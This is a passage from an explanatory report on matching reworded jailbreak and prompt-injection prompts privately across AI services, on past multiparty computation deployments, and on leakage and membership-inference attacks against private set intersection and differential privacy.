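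*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) uses fuzzy PSI to help humanitarian organisations find people who have registered for aid more than once. Names and birth dates often contain errors, so exact matching misses many duplicates. xDup turns each record into a string of bits and looks for strings that differ in only a few places. It takes three hours for an aid programme with about 100,000 registrations, its target size, while earlier methods took 84 times as long. On artificial data with common recording errors, it missed 0.6% of duplicates.

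These results may not carry over to abuse logs, because Rausch and colleagues assume that most errors are accidental. They say their approach is unsuitable if people can lie about their details undetected. Someone trying to avoid a ban can open an account under a false name or rewrite a prompt until it no longer resembles the original.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) argues that neither exact nor fuzzy PSI can match records by meaning. It proposes using a language model inside a secure enclave instead.

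### BinaryShield

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) presents a way to match reworded prompts without an enclave. The researchers work at Microsoft, which runs separate AI services for businesses, consumers and software developers. Privacy rules can prevent these services from sharing users' prompts with each other, so one service may miss an attack that another has caught. The researchers focus on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text causes a model to ignore its proper instructions. They count jailbreaks as prompt injection.

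When a service catches a suspicious prompt, BinaryShield turns it into a short fingerprint in four steps:

1. **Redaction.** Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with general placeholders.
2. **Embedding.** A language model converts the remaining text into a list of numbers, 768 in the main tests. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Binary quantization.** The software replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
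4. **Randomized response.** The software flips each bit with a small probability, which is a form of differential privacy.

For example, the numbers 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.6 become 1010 in the third step. If the fourth step flips only the last bit, the fingerprint is 1011.

The service sends the fingerprint to the others, which make fingerprints of their own logged prompts and count the bits that differ. Two random 768-bit fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, so a much smaller difference suggests that the prompts are related. A service might use this to find attacks that its own detector missed, and it must count those misses to measure recall.

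The amount of noise depends on a privacy setting, α:

probability of flipping a bit = 1 / (e^α + 1)

A lower α means more noise and more privacy, but less accurate matching. Gill and colleagues tested several settings on prompts that GPT-4o had completely paraphrased:

| α | Bits flipped | F1 on paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 |

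They compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that gives similar fingerprints to texts with similar wording. Both were almost perfect when GPT-4o had replaced only a few words. On full paraphrases, SimHash's F1 fell to 0.77, while BinaryShield's was 0.94 at α = 2.

This F1 score measures how well the method recognises two versions of the same attack, not how well a detector recognises harmful requests. It also comes from a test in which half of the pairs were real matches, a much larger share than in a real service. In a more realistic test, the researchers hid the attacks among real users' messages to make a log of 100,000 prompts. BinaryShield ranked the correct match first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for embeddings without privacy protection. All the prompts were in English.

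BinaryShield is neither PSI nor MPC. A service that receives a BinaryShield fingerprint can keep it and compare it with as many prompts as it likes, whereas a firm using PSI needs the other firm's help to test guesses. The privacy of the original prompt depends entirely on the redaction, the information lost in quantization and the noise.

That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because α applies to each bit separately. At α = 2, a bit is about seven times as likely to be right as wrong, so the pattern of all 768 bits is in very little doubt even though each bit is considerably uncertain. Gill and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct prompts from their fingerprints.

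BinaryShield was designed for services within one company. Its paper considers values of α from 2 to 2.5 reasonable there because the company already has other security measures. Competing firms would probably want more noise, which means a lower α. At α = 1, BinaryShield ranked the correct match first only 44% of the time in a log of 50,000 prompts.

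## Where have organisations already computed on pooled sensitive data this way?

Organisations have used MPC on real business and government records since at least 2008. They have used it to set a market price, measure a city's pay gap, link tax records to university records and add up the losses from cyberattacks. Most of these cases involved simple calculations, and contracts, bad data and scripting errors often caused more trouble than the cryptography. There is no known public account of AI developers using MPC to measure a shared detector on their abuse logs.

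### A price for sugar-beet contracts

In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe an auction they built for Danish farmers to trade contracts to deliver sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor. The farmers needed a national market for these contracts when the EU cut its support for the crop. The researchers believe the auction was the first large-scale practical use of MPC.

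Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at every possible price, and the auction had to find the price at which supply met demand. These bids reveal a lot about a farmer's finances and productivity, and Danisco could have used them when it renegotiated the contracts. But the farmers could not exclude Danisco from the auction, because it administered the contracts and some farmers had pledged theirs as security for debts to the company.

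Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore ran the auction together, each with its own computer. The farmers' software split every bid into shares using Shamir's scheme, so no single computer could read it. The three computers added up supply and demand at each of 4,000 prices. They compared the two totals at the middle price, discarded the half of the list that could not contain the answer, and repeated this until one price was left, which took only about 12 comparisons.

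The auction took place on 14 January 2008 with 1,229 bidders. They submitted some 2,400 bids, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008), and the bids contained about 9 million separate numbers. The computers revealed the price and the amount each farmer would trade at that price. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

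Three ordinary laptops did the calculation. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time it, because they thought it wrong to compute anything they had not told the farmers about. In test runs with random bids, the laptops spent more time decrypting the inputs than searching for the price once there were 500 or more bidders.

The protocol assumed semi-honest parties. None of the three operators seriously expected the others to attack the system, but none wanted to be responsible for storing everyone's bids. With an ordinary auction, they would have had to agree on who could see the data and who was liable for a leak. Bogetoft and colleagues think this discussion might have stopped the project, because the parties' interests conflicted. They did not protect the auction against dishonest bidders, who would have had to rewrite the bidding software to cheat and had little to gain.

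### A pay gap from sums alone

The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to compare the pay of men and women across the city's employers, who would not show anyone their payrolls. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev et al., 2016) describes the system Boston University built for this comparison. About 40 employers used it in 2015 and about 70 in 2016.

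The system only has to add up numbers:

1. Each employer adds a random number, called a mask, to its payroll total and sends the result to the university's server.
2. The employer also sends the mask, encrypted so that only the Council can read it.
3. The server adds up the masked totals. The Council adds up the masks and subtracts them from the server's result.

Suppose two employers have payrolls of $5 million and $3 million and choose masks of 70 million and 20 million. The server receives 75 million and 23 million, which add up to 98 million. The Council subtracts 90 million, the sum of the masks, and gets the joint payroll, $8 million. The employers repeat this for every combination of job category and demographic group.

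The university and the Council could work out each employer's figures if they colluded. Lapets and colleagues assume they would not, because both would face legal risks and neither had a clear reason to want the data. The server releases nothing until at least five employers have contributed. The researchers did not calculate how much the totals themselves might reveal.

Lapets and colleagues had considered more powerful MPC software, but the Council did not have the expertise to run a server. Their system needs only a web browser, and employers can submit their figures at different times. They say its simplicity helped decision makers feel confident they understood the guarantees. Some employers still insisted that the university and the Council sign non-disclosure agreements. Lapets and colleagues think a "non-collusion agreement" with financial penalties would have been more useful.

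One badly formatted entry could ruin the total, and nobody could look through the inputs to find it. The web form therefore warns employers about suspicious values before they submit, and they can correct their figures later. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* says employers enter data under job categories similar to those in a standard federal form, which also helps keep the entries consistent.

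According to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*, the Boston Women's Workforce Council published results from payroll data for 112,600 employees showing that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The Council repeats the measurement every two years. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the Council was still using MPC in December 2023, when it announced that the gap had shrunk by 30%.

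### Linking tax and university records

Estonian universities suspected that computing students were not graduating on time because they were taking jobs. To check this, statisticians had to link each student's university record to their tax payments, but tax secrecy law prevented the statisticians from seeing the payments. They ran the study under MPC in 2015, as *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes.

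The education ministry supplied 623,361 records and the tax authority supplied 10,495,760. They split the data between three hosts: the finance ministry's IT centre, the state information system authority and Cybernetica, which makes Sharemind, the MPC software used. In one step outside MPC, the education ministry sent the tax authority a list of students so that the study would not have to include every taxpayer.

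Most of the computing time went into preparing the data. The software had to combine each student's records, join the two datasets and match each person's income with their years of study, without revealing any of the data.

| Step | Laboratory test | Real study |
|---|---|---|
| Combining education records | 25 min | 2 h |
| Calculating monthly incomes | 18 h 10 min | 221 h 55 min |
| Calculating average yearly incomes | 1 h 55 min | 15 h 14 min |
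| Joining the datasets | 32 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Building the final table | 39 h 3 min | 141 h 11 min |
| Total | 60 h 5 min | 384 h 35 min |

The real study took more than six times as long as the test, although the test had more records. The main difference was that the real study's hosts communicated over the internet instead of a local network. Bogdanov and colleagues believe better software could make the two slowest steps up to ten times faster.

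These times do not include the reruns. At first, the software treated a student's income as missing if either of two income sources was blank, so most students appeared to earn nothing. Correcting this wasted about six days of computing. An analyst then ran the old script by mistake, which wasted more than eight days. Another analyst's error mixed up the codes for students' study status, but the resulting charts looked plausible, so nobody noticed until late in the study. The statisticians corrected some of the results, but they could not rerun every script before the hosts shut the system down as agreed, so they left some charts out of their report.

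The connection to the analysts' computer also failed repeatedly. The hosts had to restart their servers about 25 times, and each restart could take a whole working day because three organisations had to take part.

The legal preparations took months. Estonia's data protection authority decided that the study would not process personal data and needed no permission. That goes further than the European Data Protection Board's later recommendations on MPC. A legal analysis from the University of Göttingen reached the same conclusion about this study but held that every new study would need its own assessment. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code but relied on academic peer review for the protocols, because it had no cryptographers who could check them. The hosts also signed a contract promising not to collude.

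The statisticians repeated the study with a conventional method, which protects privacy by leaving out anyone who shares an educational background with fewer than two other people. This removed 10% to 30% of the students and changed some results by 4% to 13%. The MPC study could include everyone. It found that computing undergraduates did not work more than other undergraduates, contrary to what the universities had suspected.

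### Losses that companies would rather hide

*SCRAM*, by de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), presented a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for pooling records of successful cyberattacks. Unlike most payrolls and tax records, these are evidence of failure, which makes them more like the missed requests in an abuse log.

Seven large companies took part, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, they contributed data on 50 security incidents and compared their defences against a standard list of nearly 200 measures. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* adds that the data included all their financial losses from cyberattacks over two years.

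Each company encrypted its data, and a central server used homomorphic encryption to compute the totals. Nobody could read the result until every company had unlocked it with its own key. A company could therefore protect its data by refusing to unlock anything except the agreed result.

The researchers reported that the most costly failures were in stopping malware, blocking unauthorised network ports and managing security logs, each of which caused total losses of more than $1 million. All seven companies had said they blocked unauthorised ports. The researchers could not tell from the calculation whether some companies were mistaken or attackers had got past a working defence.

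*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), a paper on a rival approach, points out that the system could only count and add, and that staff had to enter the data by hand on computers disconnected from any network. One company's data was in the wrong format, which affected the analysis.

Many other companies were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing. The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, partly because a single large loss can stand out in a total based on only 50 incidents. Magrefty showed in a 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, that the platform's published totals could reveal sensitive information about individual participants.

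MIT later used SCRAM to survey municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents results from a sample of 84, combined with data from an insurance survey. It rates 12 kinds of defence out of 100, from 28 for incident response to 80 for backups. Ratings like these can help a town decide what to improve without showing which towns are doing badly.

### Hospital data and secret models

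Microsoft's *EzPC* describes a project that, unlike these, had to keep a model secret. Researchers tested a Stanford University model on chest X-rays from CARING, a medical imaging research centre, without Stanford having to reveal the model's weights or CARING its patients' images. Microsoft says this was the first secure test of a production-grade AI model.

*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) used EzPC, software that converts an ordinary machine-learning model into an MPC program, to test a model with 7 million parameters on 500 labeled images from CARING. The two-party protocol, CrypTFlow2, assumes that both sides are semi-honest. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as without protection. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100.

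MPC has become much faster since then. In 2024 Rajore and colleagues ran a larger model in a third of a second per image, although they used powerful GPUs. Microsoft argues for MPC mainly because it avoids the legal agreements that hospitals and AI companies otherwise need, which often take several months to complete.

Hospitals may also want to compare their data before they agree to share it, because adding records from a very different hospital can make a model that predicts deaths in intensive care worse. *Dataset-to-Dataset Evaluation Before (and Without) Sharing Data* (Fuentes, Xu and Chen) presents SecureKL, a method that measures how different two hospitals' records are. Under MPC, it trains a simple model to predict which hospital a record came from, then runs the model on the first hospital's records and averages its scores. The hospitals see only this average, which is near 0.5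 if the model can hardly tell their records apart and higher if the records differ.

Fuentes and colleagues tested SecureKL on existing data from 12 hospitals, so this was an experiment and not yet a real use. MPC reproduced the original measure accurately: its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with those from the same method without encryption. But the measure itself was not very informative about whether sharing would help. Across pairs of hospitals, the correlation between the score and the actual change in the prediction model's AUC was only −0.18.

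*Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022) describes an earlier method for estimating how much a new dataset would improve a particular model. If the estimate itself is too sensitive to share, the two sides can reveal only whether it passes a threshold. They still have to tell each other the number of records and the data format first.

### What made these projects workable

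The table compares the five uses on real data. SCRAM is the only project in which each data owner kept a veto over what the others could read (third column).

| Project | Data owners | What keeps the data private |
|---|---|---|
| Danish auction | 1,229 farmers | No two of the three operators collude |
| Boston pay gap | About 40 employers, later 70 | The university and the Council do not collude |
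| Estonian study | Two government bodies | No two of the three hosts collude |
| SCRAM, first round | Seven companies | Each company unlocks only the agreed result |
| Chest X-ray test | One model owner and one image owner | Both sides follow the protocol |

The auction, the pay study and SCRAM needed little more than addition and a few comparisons. Someone also had to bring the participants together and explain the system to their lawyers and managers. The Council did this in Boston, where employers had already committed to examining their pay, and a university did it for SCRAM. The participants agreed on the data format beforehand, which was a list of prices for the auction, a set of job categories for the pay study and a checklist of defences for SCRAM.

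They also ran the calculations rarely. Boston's employers submit data every two years, and the Estonian study was a single project. This leaves time to check everything but gives participants few chances to discover mistakes. An analyst can usually find an error by looking at the data, which MPC prevents. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest publishing some harmless totals during the calculation so that analysts can check that they look sensible.

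Most accounts of these systems come from the people who built them, and failed attempts are less likely to become well known. Bogdanov and colleagues mention that researchers tried in 2004 to use MPC for the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of university computing departments. The technology was ready, but the project met resistance and did not go ahead.

### How AI developers differ

With an open-weight detector, developers would only need to add up their counts, as Boston's employers already do with much larger tables of numbers. A closed detector would be more like the chest X-ray model, but it would take free text as input and might have a thousand times as many parameters. None of these projects ran a language model on private text.

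The true labels would be harder to agree on than payroll figures. An employer can look up what it paid its staff, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a request for information on explosives is harmful. One detector, Qwen3Guard, has a "controversial" category for such cases. If one developer's reviewers are stricter than another's, their counts will measure different things, and the joint total will not reveal the difference. SCRAM's researchers faced a milder version of this problem and asked the companies to appoint employees who could help write the questions and collect the answers.

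The detector measurement would also have far fewer participants than the computations in Denmark or Boston. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would exceed Boston's minimum of five by one, and the three planning a new standards body would not meet it. SCRAM, which had seven companies, is the closest comparison, and its totals revealed too much.

With so few participants, each also has more influence over the result. One of 70 employers can usually do little to change a city's pay gap by misreporting its payroll, but a large AI developer could substantially change a joint recall figure by leaving out some requests that the detector missed. Fuentes and colleagues assume that no hospital acts maliciously, and warn that this is harder to defend in more competitive industries.

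AI developers have taken part in two related projects, the Gemini test in secure enclaves and OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models, but neither pooled abuse logs from several developers.

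## What can leak even when the cryptography holds?

SCRAM's encryption worked as intended, but its published totals could still reveal sensitive information about individual companies. Cryptographers call this output leakage. *Achieving Secure and Differentially Private Computations in Multiparty Settings* (Acar, Celik and colleagues, 2017) points out that MPC does not prevent it, because MPC protects the computation but does not limit what the result reveals.

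### Subtracting one total from another

The detector missed 40 harmful requests at firm A, 25 at firm B and 35 at firm C, and the secure sum gives the total, 100. Any two of the firms can subtract their combined count from the total to work out the third's. If only two firms take part, each can work out the other's count on its own.

A firm that acts alone also learns the other firms' combined count. Firm C knows that A and B missed 65 requests between them, so neither can have missed more than that. This matters most when one firm is much larger than the others. If the counts were 900, 5 and 5, each small firm would know that the other two had missed 905, only 5 more than the large firm's true count.

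The firms could publish joint recall and keep the totals secret. This reveals less, but it can still leak information about each firm's recall. Suppose two firms learn that their joint recall is 90%, and firm A knows that its own is 80%. Joint recall is a weighted average of the two firms' recalls, so firm B's must be above 90%. If A also knows roughly how many harmful requests B receives, it can estimate B's recall.

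Differencing means comparing two results from nearly the same data. Suppose the three firms run the secure sum on Monday and get 100. On Tuesday firm C deletes one user's only logged request, nothing else changes, and they run the sum again and get 99. Anyone who knows about the deletion can compare the two totals and learn that the request was harmful and that the detector missed it, which neither total would reveal alone.

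The same subtraction can reveal a whole company's count. If firm D joins and the total rises from 100 to 160, the others learn that D missed 60 requests. Daily changes in real logs make exact subtraction harder, but not if the firms repeat the measurement on a fixed set of requests.

The Boston pay study led other researchers to study how much such results reveal. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, calculated what an average salary reveals about one person's pay, including when someone computes the average several times over overlapping groups. *McFIL* (2023) presents a tool that measures how much a given function leaks, and applies it to simplified versions of the Boston calculation. One version gives a participant the exact average of its own salary and one other, so it can work out the other salary. Another tells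 the participant only whether its own figure is below the average. This reveals much less, although a participant that can ask again with a different figure narrows the range each time.

### Finding out who is on a private list

Private set intersection (PSI) can hide both parties' lists and reveal only how many entries they have in common. But each participant chooses its own list, so it may be able to work out which of its entries are also on the other party's list by running the protocol several times with different lists. This attack, called membership inference, works without breaking any encryption or deviating from the protocol.

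If AI developers compared lists of banned accounts, membership inference could show that a rival had banned a particular person. If they compared all their accounts, it could reveal a rival's customers. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, note that revealing to another organisation even one person's membership in a dataset may violate privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

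Even if a protocol reveals only the number of matches, an attacker can sometimes identify members of the list. In tests of three realistic scenarios, attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average. One scenario was COVID-19 contact tracing, in which phones exchange random-looking tokens when people are near each other. In 135 runs, the better of two attacks found 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients. It used the fact that people with certain characteristics are more likely to be on the list.

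*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2024), a paper by three TikTok researchers, presents attacks designed for cases where the parties limit the number of runs or add noise to the count. One kind of attack identifies fewer people but is always right about them. The other identifies more by guessing, while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level. In a small example, an attacker has a list of eight people, three of whom are on the other party's list, and may run the protocol only twice. On average, the attacker learns the status of 0.93 people with certainty, compared with 0.57 for a simpler strategy. The researchers also tested their attacks on real data from COVID-19 tracking and online advertising, and concluded that PSI alone may not provide enough privacy.

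Private Join and Compute reveals both the number of matching entries and the sum of the numbers attached to them. Falzon and Tang showed that a participant could recover the matches and the other party's number for each one. When 10 of an attacker's 1,000 targets were on the other list, the attacker needed 133 runs to recover everything exactly, compared with 1,000 for checking the targets one at a time. In a smaller example, a single run revealed that two of three targets were on the list, along with their exact values.

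Google's documentation suggests removing unusual values, stopping if there are too few matches and adding noise. Falzon and Tang found these precautions insufficient, because some of their attacks use no unusual values and one still works with a small amount of noise. They assumed, in the attacker's favour, that the other party's data stays the same between runs and that the attacker knows the smallest and largest values it could contain. Their experiments used artificial data and simulated the protocol's output.

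The findings also apply to the older Google protocol that adds up only one party's numbers. The US Census Bureau team used this kind of calculation to measure a model's accuracy for one demographic group. There, learning that someone is on the Bureau's list would reveal the person's race or ethnicity, which the method was supposed to hide.

Limiting the number of runs does not prevent leaks that take only one or two. In *Beyond the Output*, Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026) studied private set union, which gives two parties their combined list without showing which entries they have in common. A participant that submits an empty list receives the other party's whole list, so designers often suggest a minimum list size. Raguso and colleagues found that a participant could respect the minimum and still identify every common entry in two runs. With up to a million entries on the other list,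 the attack took between 0.74 and 3.13 seconds. A version that reveals only the size of the combined list is also vulnerable, but attacking it takes more runs.

They then examined a system from Meta that matches records by several identifiers, such as names and email addresses. To save computing time, it shows one party more than the matches, including which disguised values appear together in the other party's records. An attacker could use this extra information to partly reconstruct those records after a single run, so later updates to the other party's data would not prevent the attack. Meta's system was supposed to be secure against semi-honest parties, but such parties are usually assumed to enter their real data. The attackers in all these studies follow the protocol but choose their data strategically.

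Some PSI protocols leak because, as a shortcut, they store each list in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. A set of hash functions assigns each entry to several positions in the row, and the software changes the bits there to 1. To check whether an entry is on the list, the software looks up the bits at that entry's positions. If they are all 1, the entry counts as a match, although other entries may have set those bits.

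Vos, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Insecurity of Bloom Filter-Based Private Set Intersections*, show that these false matches compromise privacy as well as accuracy. Whether one occurs depends on what else is on the other party's list, so a participant can choose entries whose false matches reveal whether a particular person is on it. They measured the attacker's success on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (always right). The table shows results for an attacker who has narrowed the possible entries on the other party's list to a set twice the list's size.

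| Chance of a false match | 256 entries | 4,096 entries | 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 1 in a million | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| About 1 in a billion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Making false matches rare enough to be safe requires filters 4.5 to 20 times larger than usual, which removes the speed advantage. Vos and colleagues suggest several alternatives. The parties could replace the public hash functions with an oblivious pseudorandom function, so that nobody can test large numbers of entries beforehand. They could also use very slow hash functions, or have a trusted outsider approve each list. Outside approval would also help against other attacks that depend on made-up lists, but the outsider may have to see private data.

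### What an accuracy curve reveals

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's recall and false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. An exact curve can reveal the labels of individual records, but researchers often publish these curves without considering them sensitive.

Suppose a detector gives five requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As the threshold falls, the detector flags one more request at a time. Each harmful request raises recall and moves the curve up, while each harmless one raises the false-positive rate and moves the curve to the right. A curve that goes up, up, right, up and right shows that the third and fifth requests are harmless and the others are harmful.

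The AUC can also reveal a lot about a small dataset, even though it is a single number. In this example it is 5/6, because the harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. There are 30 ways to label five requests with at least one harmful and one harmless, and only two give 5/6. Someone who knew that three of the requests were harmful could rule out one of the two and recover every label.

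With thousands of requests, a great many sets of labels produce the same AUC, so an attacker needs to know much more beforehand. Matthews and Harel (2013) studied such an attacker in *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues*. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) reports that, in their simulation with 100 records, an attacker who had the ROC curve and already knew 90% of the labels could recover the other 10% with high accuracy. The 2015 paper also shows that AUC scores can reveal some of the secret labels in contests where entrants submit predictions and receive an AUC in return.

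A developer that supplied 90% of the requests in a joint measurement would already know 90% of the labels. If it also had the exact joint ROC curve and the total numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it could subtract its own counts at every threshold. If only one other developer took part, this would reveal that developer's complete ROC curve. It would not reveal the text of the requests, because the curve is computed only from scores and labels.

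Baykara and colleagues' method avoids this subtraction by revealing the joint AUC without the curve. Publishing recall at one or two agreed thresholds would also reveal less than a full curve.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result, has an exact definition. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is a calculation that includes the noise, and S is any set of possible results. The calculation is differentially private if

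Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, so it also applies to differencing attacks.

A common way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

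density of noise x = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b), where b = Δ / ε

The sensitivity Δ is the largest change that one record can make to the result. Adding or removing one request changes a count by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and b = 1/ε for counts.

In the differencing example, the true total was 100 on Monday and 99 on Tuesday. At ε = 1, the noise might be +0.4 on Monday and +1.6 on Tuesday. The firms would then publish 100.4 and 100.6, so the total would appear to have risen. Someone comparing the two figures could no longer tell whether the detector had missed the deleted request.

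The table shows what different values of ε would mean for Monday's total. The last column is for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the deleted request was one of the misses.

| ε | Noise scale b | Range containing 95% of published totals | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 70 to 130 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 97 to 103 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 99 to 101 | 95% |

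If the logs contain exactly 1,000 harmful requests and true recall is 90%, the published figure would usually fall between 87% and 93% at ε = 0.1, and between 89.7% and 90.3% at ε = 1. The error at ε = 1 hardly matters for a result based on so many requests.

The same amount of noise distorts recall much more in small categories, because the counts are smaller. Suppose the logs contain only 20 requests for help with biological weapons, and the detector missed two of them. At ε = 1, the published number of misses would usually be between −1 and 5, which corresponds to a recall between 75% and 105%. For the same reason, the noisy AUC in the tests by Baykara and colleagues was accurate on a large dataset and meaningless on a small one.

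Noise small enough to be practical does not hide a company's score. If firms A and B subtract their counts from the noisy total at ε = 1, they still learn C's count of 35 to within about 3. To hide a firm's entire contribution, the noise would have to cover Δ, the largest change that one firm could make to the total. If a firm might have missed up to 100 requests, Δ would be 100, and a true total of 100 could easily appear as anything from −200 to 400. Differential privacy can therefore protect individual users in a joint measurement with little loss of accuracy, but using it to protect one of only three firms would make the result useless.

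A user who appears many times also gets less protection. If someone sent 20 of the requests, ε = 0.1 for each request amounts to ε = 2 for the user. The firms could protect users equally by counting at most one request from each user, though this would change what they measure.

Privacy losses also add up over time. Ten results at ε = 0.1 from the same records have a combined ε of 1. If the firms recalculated the same total with fresh noise every day, anyone could average the results and get close to the true figure. The firms therefore have to set a total privacy budget and stop releasing results when they have used it up.

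The parties must also decide who adds the noise. Acar and colleagues explain that a trusted organisation could collect the data and add noise once, but often no such organisation exists. If every firm adds the full amount to its own count, nobody needs to trust a collector, but the errors accumulate. With three firms and b = 10, the standard deviation of the error rises from about 14 to 24.

Acar and colleagues avoid most of this extra error by having each party add only part of the noise. The parts combine into noise of the intended size, while homomorphic encryption hides the individual contributions. Fitting a simple statistical model to data from 20 parties with 10,000 records took less than a minute, and the noise reduced accuracy about as much as it would have with a trusted collector. However, colluding parties know their own parts of the noise and could subtract them.

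Researchers have also adapted differential privacy to accuracy curves. Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, use part of the privacy budget to choose a set of thresholds and the rest to add noise to the counts at those thresholds. Because the noise might make the curve dip, they then adjust it so that it never goes down. *DPAUC* (2022) presents a method for several data holders. Baykara and colleagues tested it and found that its central server could still infer sensitive information about each participant's data, including that participant's AUC. Noise that protects the published result may not protect the messages used to compute it, which is a reason to combine noise with encryption.

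Tests on systems that analyse AI conversations suggest that noise can help even when the formal guarantee is weak. Anthropic's Clio analyses how people use its models, and Google's Urania does a similar job with differential privacy. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* discusses a paper that tested the same attacks on both. Urania resisted them much better, even at ε = 25. At that setting, the definition allows one record to make a result about 72 billion times more likely, so it guarantees almost nothing. The attacks tested were evidently much weaker than the worst case the definition covers, but a better attack might still succeed.

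### Fewer runs, larger groups and more participants

Several simpler defences leave the result exact, including running the calculation rarely. Jiang and colleagues give a limit of 15 queries a day as an example of current practice. At that rate, an attacker could complete Falzon and Tang's 133 runs in nine days. Boston's employers calculate their pay gap every two years, so the same attack would take more than 250 years. AI developers could also measure their shared detector infrequently, although a detector that changes every few months would need more frequent tests.

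Another defence is a minimum group size, such as the five-employer minimum in Boston. Jiang and colleagues say that a PSI system from Apple reveals the number of matches only when it exceeds a threshold. This prevents an attacker from testing one person at a time, but it does not prevent differencing, because a group of 500 and the same group without one person can both be above the minimum.

More participants make it harder to isolate one of them. With three firms, two must collude to learn the third's exact count. With 70 employers, the other 69 would all have to collude, and even a fairly large group would learn only the sum of the remaining payrolls. Adding participants also reduces the relative error from noise, because the amount needed to hide one firm stays the same while the total grows.

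AI developers cannot easily use this defence because few of them have large abuse logs. If all six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement took part, five would have to collude to learn the sixth's exact count. But four colluding companies could calculate the sum of the other two's counts, and if one of those counts was much larger than the other, the sum would be a good estimate of it.

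### If the cryptography does not hold

All of this assumes the cryptography works. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

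The statement does not name any algorithms, so nobody outside a small group can say whether the problem affects the protocols used for MPC and PSI. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency notice that is equally vague. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he was briefed. Prince advises people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used kinds of public-key cryptography. He cannot share the details, and neither company has confirmed this.

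If Prince is right, PSI could be affected, since Google's version uses elliptic curves to mask identifiers. Garbled circuits could also be vulnerable if the parties use one of these systems for oblivious transfer. Baykara and colleagues' encrypted AUC calculation relies on lattices, a different area of mathematics that several post-quantum standards also use. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, but they do not discuss homomorphic encryption.

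A future break in the cryptography could also expose old data. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt it later. Someone who recorded a PSI run today might be able to unmask the lists in a few years, when the email addresses on them could still identify people accused of abuse.

The secure sum is different because the security of its secret sharing, like that of Shamir's scheme, doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Faster computers or new mathematics would not help someone with too few shares recover the secret.

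The firms send the shares over a network and usually protect the connections with ordinary encryption. If an eavesdropper could read every message in the earlier example, it would see the 333 and 195 that firm A sent and the 700 and 90 that it received. It would also see firm A announce 302. Subtracting 700 and 90 from 302 gives 512 modulo 1,000, which is the share that firm A kept. The three shares add up to 1,040, which is 40 modulo 1,000, so the eavesdropper would learn that firm A's detector missed 40 requests.

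## Would the joint figure be right?

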